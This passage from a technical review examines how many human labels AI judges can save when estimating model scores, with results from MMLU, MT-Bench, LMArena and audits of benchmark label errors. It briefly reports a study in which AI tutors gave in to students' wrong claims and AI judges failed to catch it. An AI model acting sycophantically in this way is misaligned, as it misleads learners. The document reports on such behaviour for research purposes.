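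All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead always improved accuracy on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The loss was smaller in the other direction. On the weaker models' answers, judges trained on the stronger group scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on the weaker group. Singh and colleagues also found that judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

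A few points of accuracy can matter a good deal. If a judge is right in 80% of comparisons between evenly matched models and errs equally in both directions, τ is 1.56, but if its accuracy falls by six points, τ drops to 1.30. Retraining recovers some of the loss, but it needs correct verdicts on the new model's answers. In mathematics, an answer key supplies those verdicts cheaply. Where only experts can supply them, labels for retraining use up some of the budget the judge was meant to save.

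## Savings measured on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on three benchmarks, using models from 2023 and 2024. For each pair of judge and evaluated model, they measured the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts, then used it to calculate the label-savings factor the pair would reach with unlimited verdicts. The table lists the results most relevant to judges that are better than the model they evaluate.

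| Benchmark | Judge | Evaluated model | Which is more accurate | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | judge, by 5 points | below 2 |
| MMLU | flagship models | Llama 2 7B | judge, by far | above 2 |
| MMLU, graded verdicts | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 | evaluated model | below 2 |
| MMLU, graded verdicts | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 | judge, slightly | below 2 |
| MMLU, graded verdicts | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3 70B | judge, by 5 points | slightly above 2 |
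| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | six chatbots | varies | below 2, sometimes close |
| TruthfulQA | Palmyra X | Llama 2 7B | judge | below 2 |

Earlier attempts to debias AI judges had similar results. Dorner and colleagues report that the effective sample size in those studies rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

### Multiple-choice questions

MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects. The label records whether the evaluated model chose the correct option. The judge answers the same question and passes the evaluated model if both chose the same option. An evaluator with an answer key doesn't need such a judge, but researchers can use the key to measure how many human labels the judge would have saved. Dorner and colleagues took most of the answers from HELM, a public leaderboard, and pooled all subjects into one test.

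GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 70B answered 79%, yet GPT-4 could not double the effective number of labels for Llama 3 70B. The reason is the exact ceiling from the second section. For a model with b = 0.79, a pass-or-fail judge needs agreement above 86.3% to double the labels, and even that is enough only if all its errors are false rejections.

GPT-4's agreement was probably above 86.3%, but the wrong answers it shared with Llama 3 70B counted as false acceptances, the more damaging kind of error here. Suppose both models are wrong on 12% of the questions and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the average rate that Kim and colleagues found for four-option questions. GPT-4 would make 72 false acceptances and 40 false rejections per 1,000 questions. Its agreement would be 88.8%, but τ would be only 1.7. At the same 60% rate, τ stays between about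 1.7 and 1.9 no matter how many questions both models get wrong.

If the two models swap roles, the saving shrinks further. Under the same assumptions, Llama 3 70B would have a τ of only 1.2 as a judge of GPT-4. This fits the finding that τ on MMLU was often well below two.

Llama 2 7B was the only model for which pass-or-fail judges had a τ above two. It is much weaker than the others, so a judge can make more errors and still reach that level. A judge that makes 72 false acceptances and 40 false rejections has a τ of 1.7 for Llama 3 70B, but the same errors would give a τ of 2.5 for a model that is right half the time.

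Dorner and colleagues also compared the measured factors with the lower and upper limits that follow from balanced agreement. The factors were consistently much closer to the lower limit, so an evaluator who knows only a judge's balanced agreement and the approximate model score should expect a saving near that limit.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Dorner and colleagues built labels and verdicts as they had on MMLU and used the three highest-ranked models on the benchmark's HELM leaderboard as judges. Even the strongest of them, Palmyra X, did not reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of two when it judged Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in the test.

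A judge can be much more accurate than the evaluated model and still make too many mistakes to save more than half of the human labels. As the second section showed, a pass-or-fail judge needs agreement above 82.8% to save that many for any model. The questions may also reduce the savings, because a common misconception can lead the judge and the model to the same wrong answer.

### Chatbot comparisons

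MT-Bench tests how well chatbots follow instructions, using questions that have no answer key. Two models respond to the same prompt, and human experts choose the better response. A model's label is 1 if the experts preferred its response, and the judge's verdict is GPT-4's choice between the same two responses.

The benchmark's creators published expert and GPT-4 judgments for six models. Where several experts judged the same pair of responses, Dorner and colleagues took the majority vote. They dropped ties and excluded the response to the follow-up question in each conversation. A model's score is its win rate over all remaining comparisons.

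The factors on MT-Bench came closer to two than most of those on MMLU, but none exceeded two. The MT-Bench judges agree with experts about 85% of the time, and at that rate the exact ceiling is at most 2.2 at any win rate. The ceiling exceeds two only for models that win between a quarter and three quarters of their comparisons. Even then, a factor above two would require the judge's errors to fall mostly in the direction that raises the factor, since evenly split errors give at most 1.96.

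### Graded verdicts and single subjects

In another experiment on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the judge's confidence as the verdict. They ran the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, on every question and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to 1. The verdict was the probability of the evaluated model's answer. If the judge gave 0.7 to A and 0.2 to B, a model that answered B received a verdict of 0.2.

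Graded verdicts saved more labels than pass-or-fail verdicts for every evaluated model. For Llama 3 70B, which was 5 points less accurate than the judge, graded verdicts raised τ from below two to slightly above two. The theory allows this, since at b = 0.79 an ideal judge can double the labels at error rates up to 13.7% with pass-or-fail verdicts and up to 16.6% with graded ones.

The factor stayed below two for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were only slightly less accurate than the judge, and for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate. A lead of about 5 points for the judge was therefore just enough to reach a factor of two on this benchmark, and only because the judge's output included its confidence.

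A judge might do better in particular subjects, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor τ separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They compared each result with the estimate from that subject's labels alone, so the factors exclude any benefit from dividing the questions by subject. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor was higher in most subjects than in the pooled test, but it did not exceed two in any subject.

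When the stronger models judged GPT-4, τ exceeded two in 6 of the 57 subjects with Claude as the judge and in only 1 with Llama 3.1 405B. Both judges had only a small lead over GPT-4. If GPT-4 answers 84% of a subject's questions correctly, the judge needs agreement above 88.4% for τ to exceed two, again in the best case. The few results above two are also uncertain. MMLU averages about 250 questions per subject, so at that accuracy GPT-4 would get only about 40 wrong in a typical subject, and a handful of lucky or unlucky verdicts can change τ considerably.

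### Newer judges and human votes

Chen and colleagues published the error rates of both judges, GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-5.2, on the Chatbot Arena votes described in the first section. Every comparison included Claude Opus 4, which won 52.3% of the votes against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.1% against Qwen3-235B. We can use the formula for ρ² to calculate the label savings with unlimited judge verdicts from these win rates and the measured p and q.

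| Claude Opus 4 against | Judge | p | q | Agreement | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 71% | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 57% | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.50 | 65% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 73% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.44 | 56% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 56% | 1.02 |

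In all six cases, the agreement is higher than Claude's win rate, in one case by 23 percentage points. The factor-of-two theorem therefore doesn't apply to any of them, yet even the best judge makes 200 votes equivalent to only about 256. For a model that wins half its comparisons, a judge with equal error rates needs p + q of about 1.71 to double the effective number of votes, and the highest value here is 1.46.

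Each pair of rates comes from only 41 to 49 votes, so the individual factors are rough. The confidence intervals show no sign of a saving. A standard 90% interval from the same number of votes without a judge would be about 24 to 26 percentage points wide, slightly narrower than the weighted estimator's 27 to 30, although the two kinds of interval are not calculated in exactly the same way.

A larger dataset gives a more precise result. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) took comparisons from the same platform, now called LMArena, removed ties, and had GPT-5.2 judge the remaining 39,716. They then estimated the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, a 2023 model that won 76.0% of its 5,360 comparisons.

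GPT-5.2 is far more capable than the model it judged, but it agreed with the human votes on only 72.05% of these comparisons. A judge that always chose GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed on 76%. The correlation between verdict and vote was 0.1822, so τ is about 1.03, and 200 human votes with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 207 without it. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 recognized about 85% of GPT-4-1106-Preview's wins but only about a third of its losses.

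This judge is the better model, but it still meets the theorem's condition because its agreement is lower than the model score. A judge that writes better responses may still be poor at predicting which response a particular user will prefer. Xu and Sun describe human preferences as noisy, and some votes may depend on tastes that no judge could infer from the text.

They also tried using GPT-5.2's verdicts only for comparisons where it seemed likely to agree with the human vote. A classifier predicted this agreement from the prompt and both responses. With 100 to 500 human votes and 1,000 or 2,000 further verdicts, this filtered estimate had a clearly lower error than the votes alone, while the ordinary weighted estimate was only marginally better than the votes alone.

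The filter goes beyond the theorem's assumptions because it uses the content of the prompt and responses. But the classifier must be trained on human votes, which reduces the saving unless those votes already exist, for instance from evaluations of other models.

### Trained and combined judges

A smaller judge trained on human preferences can save more labels than a larger general one. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) compares judges by their "human annotation saving ratio" s, the share of human labels that a weighted correction makes unnecessary. A saving ratio of s corresponds to a τ of 1/(1 − s), so τ is above two only when s is above 50%. After fine-tuning, Skywork-8B had a higher saving ratio than GPT-4 on both benchmarks in the study.

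The researchers also tested the predicted savings by repeatedly drawing samples of human labels and measuring the error of the estimate with and without the judge. If the prediction is right, the estimate with the judge should need only 1 − s times as many labels for the same error. The measured error curves matched this almost exactly, even though the researchers had to estimate the weight on the judge's verdicts from the data. This supports converting correlations into label savings, as the calculations above do, at least when there are enough labels to estimate the weight well.

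Arawjo tested a combination of judges on 860 essays by students learning English in the United States. Six models from six providers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, scored each essay from 1 to 5, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The trusted label was the average score of two trained raters. The essays covered four topics, and the test simulated a researcher who has 30 labelled essays per topic and wants to know whether essay quality differs between topics.

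The squared correlation was 0.42, which made the 30 labels per topic equivalent to about 47, a factor of 1.6. With unlimited essays, the factor would have been about 1.7. The weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, was 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial agreement". So a judge can meet a widely used standard of reliability and still save less than half of the human labels.

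The correction also guarded against finding false differences between topics. Tests on the judges' raw scores found significant differences between three of the six pairs of topics, but the raters' scores for all 860 essays showed none. The corrected test found none either. Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, it wrongly reported a difference 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

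### Reported savings above two

Claude Opus 5.5 reached the largest factor for an AI judge, about 30, on solar-cell questions when it had the reference answers (see the previous section).

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) reached savings factors of 4 to 5 without an AI judge. They used the results of earlier models to predict which questions a new model would get right, and estimated its score on the whole benchmark from its answers to a small share of the questions. A label here is the new model's scored answer to one question.

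Their method represents each model by a list of numbers for its abilities and each question by a matching list for the abilities it requires. Combining the two lists gives a predicted chance that the model answers correctly. The evaluation then proceeds one question at a time:

1. The method chooses a question at random, favoring those whose outcome is hard to predict and those that reveal most about the new model's abilities.
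2. The evaluator scores the model's answer, and the method updates its estimate of those abilities.
3. The method corrects the average prediction for the whole benchmark by the error on the chosen question. A question with twice the usual chance of selection gets half the usual weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

Wu and colleagues used results for about 4,400 models on two question sets, one with 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and one with 9,500 from five other benchmarks. They used the older half of the models as historical data and evaluated the newer half. With complete records for the older models, the method gave estimates as precise as those from four to five times as many uniformly sampled questions. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 sampled uniformly. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

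Simpler methods achieve part of this gain. The strongest alternatives used the earlier models' average score on each question, and the new method was 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as those. Wu and colleagues chose the best alternative after seeing the results, which favors the alternatives, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate the new method's advantage.

The factor-of-two limit does not apply to these savings, because the method uses information about each question and does not label a uniform random sample. The method also depends on having many earlier results. With only 0.1% of them available, its advantage over simpler methods was small and disappeared at the largest budgets. Wu and colleagues also tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with no earlier results for that benchmark, transferring what they had learned from MMLU-Pro. The factor was then at most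 1.32. A new benchmark scored by experts also starts with no record of earlier models' answers.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also used earlier models' results to choose the next question, but found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than their adaptive rules. They explain that prediction errors accumulate and that concentrating heavily on a few questions makes the estimate less stable. Mixing in some uniformly chosen questions, as Wu and colleagues' method does, is meant to reduce both problems.

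Better sampling can also help an evaluator check the judge itself. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues proposed seven ways to choose which outputs humans should label, and improved the precision of the intraclass correlation by up to 41% over random choice. This correlation measures how consistently the judge and the human raters score the same outputs. The gain in its precision does not translate into a label-savings factor for the model score.

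## When the trusted labels contain mistakes

All the savings calculations so far assume that the trusted labels are correct, but experts misread answers, answer keys contain errors, and unit tests reject working programs. When a judge is more accurate than the labels, many of its apparent errors are correct verdicts on mislabelled outputs. Label quality then limits both the measured agreement and savings, and debiasing shifts the estimate toward the errors in the labels.

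### A perfect judge and imperfect labels

This example is our own calculation. Suppose a model has a true score of b = 0.9, the judge never errs, and labellers get a random 3% of labels wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, the labellers reject 27 of the 900 good ones and accept 3 of the 100 bad ones, so the labels average 0.876.

The judge agrees with 97% of the labels. An evaluator who trusts the labels counts the 30 disagreements as judge errors, 27 of them false acceptances. The judge rejected only 97 of the 124 outputs that the labellers marked as bad, so its measured true rejection rate is 78%, even though all its verdicts are correct.

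Let e be the label error rate. The covariance of label and verdict is (1 − 2e)b(1 − b), and the only variance that the verdict leaves unexplained is that of the random mistakes, e(1 − e). With unlimited verdicts, the label-savings factor of a perfect judge is therefore

τ = 1 + b(1 − b)(1 − 2e)² / (e(1 − e))

At e = 0.03, ρ² is about 0.73 and τ about 3.7.

| Label error rate | Average label at b = 0.9 | ρ² at b = 0.9 | τ at b = 0.5 | τ at b = 0.9 | τ at b = 0.97 |
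|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.892 | 0.90 | 25 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| 3% | 0.876 | 0.73 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.860 | 0.61 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

At b = 0.9, random errors in 1% of the labels rule out a tenfold saving, and errors in more than about 7% rule out even a twofold saving. The cap on the saving is lower for better models because they fail less often, but labelling mistakes are just as common. When the model and the labels are both right 97% of the time, half of the model's measured failures are good outputs mislabelled as failures.

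Label errors also reduce the savings from an imperfect judge. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', the measured ρ² is the judge's true ρ² multiplied by the ρ² a perfect judge would get against the same flawed labels. In the running example, a 3% label error rate lowers ρ² from 0.39 to 0.29 and τ from 1.64 to 1.40.

The debiased estimate is also wrong. The perfect judge's raw pass rate is the correct 90%, but the debiased estimate centers on 87.6%. With 200 labels, its 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, the same as the bias, so the interval misses the true score about half the time. With 2,000 labels, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points and the interval almost never contains the true score. The factor of 3.7 measures how efficiently the evaluator estimates the average label, which differs from the model's true score.

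### Systematic and shared mistakes

Random mistakes in a fraction e of the labels multiply the gap between any two models by 1 − 2e. At a 3% error rate, a 5-point gap becomes 4.7 points, and the ranking stays correct. Systematic mistakes can do more harm, for example if an answer key rejects a valid notation that only one of the models uses.

The direction of systematic mistakes also matters. If labellers wrongly reject 30 good outputs per 1,000 and make no other mistakes, the labels average 0.87 and a perfect judge has a τ of 3.9. If they instead overlook 30 of the 100 bad outputs, the labels average 0.93 and τ is 3.1. Overlooked failures are dangerous in safety tests. The certification method of Feng and colleagues treats its human labels as ground truth. With the second set of labels and a large enough sample, it would probably certify that the model fails less than 8% of the time, although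 the true rate is 10%.

When the judge shares the labellers' mistakes, the measured savings rise but the estimate gets no closer to the truth. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would always agree with them, so its measured savings would have no cap. An evaluator who chose judges by their measured ρ² would prefer it to the perfect judge. A judge that is wrong on 3% of outputs and shares half of those mistakes with the labellers agrees with them on 97% of outputs, the same as the perfect judge.

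Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found what may be a real case. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and flagged items where stronger models were less likely to match the given label. On benchmarks of human preferences, one model trained to score responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels that appeared to be wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest the Skywork model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

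Wrong answer keys can also make a judge and a model appear to share more mistakes than they do. If both choose the right option and the key is wrong, the evaluator records a shared mistake and a false acceptance. Some of the matching wrong answers in the earlier study of correlated errors may have been right answers to questions with wrong keys.

### Error rates in widely used benchmarks

Recent audits have found error rates far above 3%. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. If the same model does both, the acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the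 answer key put it below 1 because of small numerical differences between hardware routines.

The corrections raised models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average. On questions where the problem or answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. The corrections also narrowed Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 from 5.1 points to 2.4. AI models helped find and repair the faulty questions, which could bias the corrections toward answers that models tend to give, but human experts made the final decisions.

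Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

For coding benchmarks, the label is usually the result of a test suite. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks, or 34% of the benchmark, to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests failed working programs because they required details missing from the instructions, and others checked too little and passed incomplete programs.

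The best model at the time passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the number of broken tasks may be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired or discarded defective tasks, leaving 642.

An audit's error rate depends on how the auditors choose the items. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited tasks, all of which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so the auditors found serious flaws in about 16% of it and left 362 tasks unexamined.

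The same effect raises the label error rate in benchmarks built from items that models get wrong. In the example with b = 0.9 and 3% label errors, a developer who keeps only the outputs labelled as failures keeps 124 out of 1,000. Of these, 27 have wrong labels, so the label error rate rises from 3% to 22%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studies this effect in image recognition. In the half of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark that comes from ImageNet, 32.4% of 5,464 images had wrong labels. The five most accurate models made about half of their errors on images with wrong or questionable labels. Correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5% but barely changed the models' ranking.

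### When experts disagree

Careful experts often disagree on open-ended tasks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI responses to medical questions met specific criteria. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. On HealthBench's own measure, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between models and physicians.

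Most cases had about two verdicts. If each case has one correct answer and physicians err independently, disagreement in 22.5% of cases implies that each physician is wrong roughly 13% of the time. Errors at that rate would limit label savings. For a model with b = 0.9, even a perfect judge would have a τ of only 1.4 when the evaluator has one physician's label per output. Some cases may have no single correct answer, and then the 13% partly reflects differences of opinion.

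Agreement with a single expert cannot show whether a judge is better than that expert. Under the same assumptions, two physicians would agree 77.5% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them 87% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes this kind of comparison by leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the AI judge or the omitted person better matches the remaining annotators. The test supports replacing people with the judge if the judge does at least as well in enough comparisons. It cannot detect a mistake that the judge and most annotators share.

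### Correcting for known label errors and repeating labels

If evaluators know how often labellers make mistakes, they can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to the human labels themselves. In the 3% example, the formula gives (0.876 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.9, which is the true score. If the evaluator assumed an error rate of 2% instead, the result would be 0.892.

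Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows the human error rates can also work out the judge's true p and q, if the judge and the labellers make independent mistakes. Estimating the human rates requires outputs whose true quality is already settled, for instance by a panel of experts. Without such outputs or repeated labels, an evaluator generally can't determine the model's true score from noisy labels.

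Repeated labelling reduces random mistakes. If three people independently label the same output and each is wrong 3% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.26% of the time. For a perfect judge at b = 0.9, using the majority vote raises τ from 3.7 to about 35 and reduces the bias from 2.4 points to 0.2.

The best way to spend a fixed labelling budget depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose an evaluator can pay for about 200 labels, enough to label 200 outputs once or 67 outputs three times. With a perfect judge, labelling 67 outputs three times cuts the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.6, because label mistakes are the only noise left. With the judge from the running example, the same choice raises the standard error from 2.0 points to 2.9, although the bias still falls to 0.2 points.

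Repeated labelling does not help when every labeller makes the same mistake. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) and *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) propose methods that combine several imperfect measurements and require no error-free labels. These methods still need assumptions about how the mistakes are related.

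### Reviewing disagreements

A cheaper approach is to have experts review only the outputs where the judge and the label differ. Suppose the judge has p = q = 0.9 and the labels contain 3% random errors. Out of 1,000 labelled outputs, the two differ on 124. The judge is wrong on 97 of these and the label is wrong on 27, so the review fixes 27 of the 30 label mistakes. But if the judge makes the same mistake as the label on 15 of the 30, the review fixes only the other 15.

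The reviewers should not assume that the judge is right, even if several models agree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines about 1,000 cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. The key was wrong on 238 of these questions and correct on 653. Replacing the key with the models' answer would have introduced far more mistakes than it fixed.

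Reviewers can also favor the judge if they know its verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) hid the benchmark labels from the people who reviewed two judges' mistakes and included a control sample where both judges matched the label. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the judges disagreed on 69 items, and the reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with the other judge, JEV, on one. The gap between the judges' scores therefore reflected a real difference in accuracy, and the benchmark labels, if anything, understated it.

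When a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, reviewing only its disagreements with the human labels can never lower the measured agreement, because each changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement. Mistakes that the judge shares with the labels stay hidden. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reviewed conflicts between human labels and two models' verdicts on whether summaries contained made-up claims. The models' measured accuracy rose, but the review kept every label that both models agreed with, so it could not reveal mistakes shared by the labels and both models. The two human reviewers disagreed with each other on 12% of the reviewed cases in one dataset and 17% in the other.

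Shared mistakes can be common. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two AI judges assessed whether AI tutors gave in to students' wrong claims. Researchers reviewed all 530 disagreements between the judges and a random sample of 100 agreements. They overturned 10 of the 100 agreed verdicts, and in all 10 both judges had missed the sycophancy. At that rate, reviewing only the disagreements would miss about 100 mistakes in every 1,000 agreed verdicts.

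More sophisticated filters also miss mistakes. Land and Bikel's method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, after weighing several models' assessments, judged that 81% of these were mislabelled or had no clear best answer. Only 3% of the roughly 18,000 unflagged items had such problems. These rates imply that the method caught roughly 700 faulty items and missed about 550.

### Sampling the agreements too

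An expert can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of the agreements and giving each mistake found there extra weight. Suppose the expert reviews all 124 disagreements in the example and a random tenth of the 876 agreements. Each label mistake among the sampled agreements then counts ten times. This makes the corrected average unbiased but noisier. If the judge shares 15 mistakes with the labels, the sample contains 1.5 of them on average, and the extra weight adds about 1.2 percentage points of standard error.

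Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, develop this idea into a method with two corrections. An expert reviews a random subset of the human-labelled items, with a higher chance of review for items on which two labellers disagree. The method uses these reviews to correct the human labels, then uses the corrected labels to debias the automated verdicts. Every item must have a known, nonzero chance of review. In experiments where the ordinary labels were informative, the method reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed labels. If the remaining error is mostly sampling noise, that is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.5 times as many expert reviews.

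If expert decisions count as the truth, ordinary human labels play the same role as an AI judge's verdicts. Dorner and colleagues note that crowdworkers can at most double the effective number of expert labels when their majority vote is less accurate than the model being evaluated.

Expert review can introduce new mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrections with those in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. The two sets differed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

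### Whose judgment is the target?

An evaluator has to define the target quantity before deciding which labels are wrong. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one that a specified review procedure would produce. The target could instead be the verdict of a particular panel, the share of outputs that a randomly chosen expert would accept, or the verdict of a verifier, if one exists.

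This choice determines whether disagreement among experts biases the estimate. If the target is the share of answers that a randomly chosen physician would accept, labels from randomly chosen physicians are unbiased, even when those physicians disagree with the majority. In the 3% example, 87.6% would then be the correct score and the judge's 90% would be too high. The cap of 3.7 would remain, because the judge cannot predict which physician will label an output. If the target is the consensus of a panel, single labels can be biased. The evaluator then needs repeated labels or an expert review to measure how far the single labels are from the consensus.

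## When the verifier's verdict is the ground truth

Some evaluations define a good output as one that passes the verifier, so there is no separate label that the verdict could disagree with. A theorem-proving benchmark can count a problem as solved if a proof checker accepts the model's proof, and a coding benchmark can count a task as solved if the model's program passes a set of tests.

Under this definition, p and q both equal 1 and the verifier's error rate is zero. The model score b is the pass rate, which the evaluator can measure without any trusted labels. At a pass rate of 80%, 10,000 verdicts give a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Getting the same precision from experts alone would take 10,000 expert labels.

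The factor-of-two limit does not apply here because it requires the agreement to be no higher than b, and an agreement of 100% meets that condition only if the model is perfect. Dorner and colleagues also exclude this case by assuming that b, p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1. With perfect agreement, ρ² equals 1 and the formula for τ divides by zero.

### What the pass rate measures

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know whether the verifier will accept a model's output, so the pass rate is all they need to measure. A mathematician who has already written a theorem in formal language may only want a proof that the checker accepts. A developer may want to know how often an AI agent's changes will pass a project's automated tests.

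More often, the verdict is a proxy for something else, such as whether a program is correct or a search result is useful. Defining success as passing the verifier then changes the target quantity. The new target differs from the original by the judge bias from the first section, which is the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections. From here on, b, p and q refer to the original meaning of "good".

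Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass 98% of the correct programs and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests wrongly pass 80 and wrongly fail 12, so the pass rate is 66.8% instead of 60%. As with any judge bias, more data does not remove this 6.8-point error.

### When the judge's own answers are the key

The change of target is most harmful when a judge's answers are used as the answer key. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect model disagrees with the key wherever the key is wrong, so it scores 90%. A copy of the judge scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time.

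Proposition 1 of Dorner and colleagues generalizes this example to models that are right wherever the judge is right, on questions with two possible answers. Using the judge's verdicts as the answer key ranks these models in reverse order of accuracy. To prove this, let x be the judge's accuracy and b the model's.

1. The model's answer matches the key if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer.
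2. Both are right on a share x of the questions, because the model is right wherever the judge is.
3. For the same reason, the model makes mistakes only where the judge is also wrong. With two possible answers, they must then have given the same wrong answer. This happens on a share 1 − b of the questions.

Adding the two shares gives

score against the key = x + (1 − b)

Each additional point of true accuracy therefore lowers the measured score by one point. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, models with true accuracies of 92%, 95% and 98% score 98%, 95% and 92%, and the middle score is correct only by coincidence.

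With more than two options, the judge and the model can both be wrong but choose different answers. If they choose the same wrong answer in a share c of the cases where both are wrong, the measured score is x + c(1 − b). The ranking is still reversed if c is above zero and the same for every model, but the differences between the scores shrink. At c = 0.6, the average that Kim and colleagues found for four-option questions, the three models score 94.8%, 93% and 91.2%. c would have to rise faster than the models' error rate falls to restore the correct order.

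Dorner and colleagues illustrate the problem on MMLU, using GPT-4's answers as the answer key. They created fictitious models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's actual mistakes until accuracy rose by a chosen amount. Each fictitious model is therefore better than Claude Sonnet, yet scoring with GPT-4's answers badly distorted the ranking.

This can happen because correcting a mistake doesn't always raise the measured score. If Claude corrects a mistake that GPT-4 also made, Claude's measured score falls. If GPT-4 had chosen a different wrong option, the score stays the same. The score rises only if GPT-4 was right, and a model that keeps improving eventually runs out of questions that it gets wrong and GPT-4 gets right.

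### AI judges that produce official scores

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) every year since 1991 to build shared tests for search systems. Human assessors read the documents that the participating systems rank highest for each query and mark the relevant ones, and these judgments become the answer key. For a typical task, this takes six contractors two to four weeks. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) notes that one TREC task in 2024 also used a language model to score search results.

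Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects that the judgment of whoever writes the answer key, whether a human assessor or a language model, sets a ceiling on measurable performance. The best possible score goes to a ranking that puts every document marked relevant ahead of all others. A system that finds a relevant document missing from the key loses points, because the evaluation treats unmarked documents as irrelevant. Soboroff adds that finding relevant documents and judging relevance are the same problem, so anyone with a model good enough to write the key would use it as the search engine.

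The ceiling applies to every answer key, including those written by people. Soboroff therefore regards "superhuman" scores on benchmarks with human-written keys as measurement error. He makes an exception for tests that compare a model with people who did not write the key, such as standardized exams.

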